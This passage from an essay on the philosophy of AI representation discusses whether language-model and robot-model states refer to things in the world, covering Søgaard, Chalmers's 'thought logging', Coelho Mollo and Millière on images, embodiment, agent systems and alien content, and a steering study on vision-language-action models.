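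Søgaard's argument shows less than it seems to, because he uses "referential" in two senses. In the weak sense, a model refers if its states match another representation of the world, such as one from a different language or an image model. In the strong sense, it refers to the world as it is in itself. He claims good evidence only for the weak sense. But ordinary reference to Cairo is a relation to a city, which fits neither sense, since a surveyor can refer to Cairo without matching another representation of it or having access to things in themselves. Matching representations are evidence of shared structure, so to show that a model refers to the city, Søgaard also needs the outside causes in his sixth position.

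His position is compatible with the duplicates argument. He objects to theories on which one of two identical models has semantics and the other doesn't. In the games example, both networks could refer, but to different things.

### What it takes to interpret a model's attitudes

David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should look for attitudes to propositions as well as concepts. People explain one another in terms of such attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI system's important attitudes over time.

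A latitude probe does not come close to providing such a log. It may show that a model's state is related to 30 degrees north, but a log entry would have to record whether the model believes Cairo is there, is only supposing so, or is writing the words of a character who believes it. Chalmers therefore considers philosophical methods of interpretation as well as probes and similar tools. One such method is radical interpretation, in which Donald Davidson and David Lewis tried to work out what a person believes and means without assuming any of it at the start.

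If externalists are right, no one could complete the log from activations alone. Logs for the Othello network and the lamp network would have the same entries until someone filled in what each entry was about. Chalmers's proposal would still improve on current evidence, because it would record how a model uses a content as well as which concept is active.

### Images, tools and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer. A model can do without them if text can provide the information and training can provide the function. Adding them isn't enough, because a new input or limb doesn't automatically give the model's states a new function.

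Coelho Mollo and Millière use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, as their example for images. Its states are connected to cats through photographs as well as words. But its training rewarded only correct matches, and they doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything in the world beyond what the matching required. They also consider systems that attach an image encoder to an already trained language model whose weights stay fixed. In these systems, the language model's states gain a link to pictures but keep whatever reference they had before.

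In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps and separate software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states had the same functions with the robot as without it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to treat Othello-GPT and CLIP unevenly. They allow that Othello-GPT's states may have acquired the function of tracking a board because tracking it was an efficient way to predict moves. Tracking cats may likewise be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. They could reply that games, unlike photographs, have strict rules, but it isn't clear why strict rules should matter to a state's function and not just to how easily researchers can identify it.

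*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that even if sceptics are right that a text-only model can't represent the world, their argument doesn't apply to models that take in images through the same kind of network. This limits the sceptics' conclusion to text-only models, but it doesn't show that adding images is enough for a model to represent the world.

Another objection is that bodies and senses matter in combination, so examples that add one at a time overlook their joint effect. A robot that sees a cup, reaches for it, misses and corrects its movement has a connection to that cup that no caption provides. Coelho Mollo and Millière largely accept this in their 2026 retrospective. They discuss vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, instructions, readings of the robot's position and records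 of its movements. Training can favour a state in such a model because that state helps the robot change the world in the intended way.

Bear Häon and colleagues tested interventions on two such models, π0 and OpenVLA, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They looked for directions in the models' activations that they could associate with words for how fast or which way to move. Activating these directions while the model was running changed how a robot moved, both in simulation and with a real arm. This result is easier to check than a change in the text a model writes, because researchers can measure the movement.

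Finding a direction that makes a robot's arm move faster doesn't show that the model refers to anything outside the robot, because the direction may be only a command to the motors. Editing a state that corresponds to a cup's position would be a better test. If the arm then reached for the edited position and later steps in the task also used that position, the model would seem to be using the state as information about where the cup is.

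The duplicates argument would apply even to that test. Two robots with the same weights could stand in identical kitchens and receive the same camera images. Each robot's internal state for the cup would presumably refer to the cup in its own kitchen, and the difference in reference would again lie outside the network. A body makes that outside fact easier to establish, because an observer can see which cup the robot is facing.

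Tools are a less clear case. When a language model looks up the current temperature in Cairo, its causal connection to a thermometer there is much shorter than the one through its training text. But if nobody trained the model to use such results, the connection has no special standing under the theory based on selection. If engineers trained it on tasks it could complete only by reading the results correctly, the states that helped it do so could have acquired the function of tracking the temperature.

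### Which part of an agent has the content

Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with search, stored notes and programs they can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the underlying model, the state of the whole system at a given moment, a part that plans, or a loop of actions that lasts for hours.

Suppose an agent arranging a trip saves the note "hotel moved to Aswan" in a file. By the next morning, the model's activations from that step are gone, but the model reads the note and books a train. Nothing in the model referred to the hotel overnight, so a researcher who probed only the model would have missed the file, which was the part of the system that recorded the hotel's location. The system wrote the note, read it and acted on it without anyone else's help.

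The same model could also be part of two agents, one that books trains in Egypt and one that plays a game set on an imaginary Nile. Its activations on reading "Aswan" might be the same in both. A theory could say that the state refers to the Egyptian city in both cases because of the model's training, and that the game-playing agent uses it to represent somewhere else, as an actor can use a real chair to represent a throne. Or it could attribute the content to the whole agent, since the two agents have different goals and records. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of a system may acquire content in different ways, through different histories and roles. Researchers would then have to specify which part a claim about reference concerns.

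### Content that matches no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that models have content people would not recognise. A model's training differs greatly from human learning, and its states may track features of the world that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept.

For example, a state might track a place's distance from the sea routes that shaped what people wrote about it. That distance depends on coastlines, trade and the history of publishing. The state would correlate with latitude, wealth and the age of a city, so probes for all three would partly succeed. Researchers who probed only for latitude might conclude that the state tracks latitude imprecisely, when it accurately tracks a different quantity that they have no word for.

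This possibility makes negative results harder to interpret. If a state often corresponds to the wrong latitude, it may misrepresent latitude or correctly represent something else. Knowing how the state was selected would help only if researchers could describe what it helped the model do.

Theories developed for animals and people may not suit artificial networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a better theory might differ a great deal from those theories, but should still distinguish content from correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which states have content, and help predict what an intervention will do. A claim that a state has alien content, meaning content that matches no human concept, would have to meet the same demands, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any failed probe. Researchers would have some reason to believe the claim if they could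 use the supposed content to predict errors and the effects of edits that no human concept predicts.
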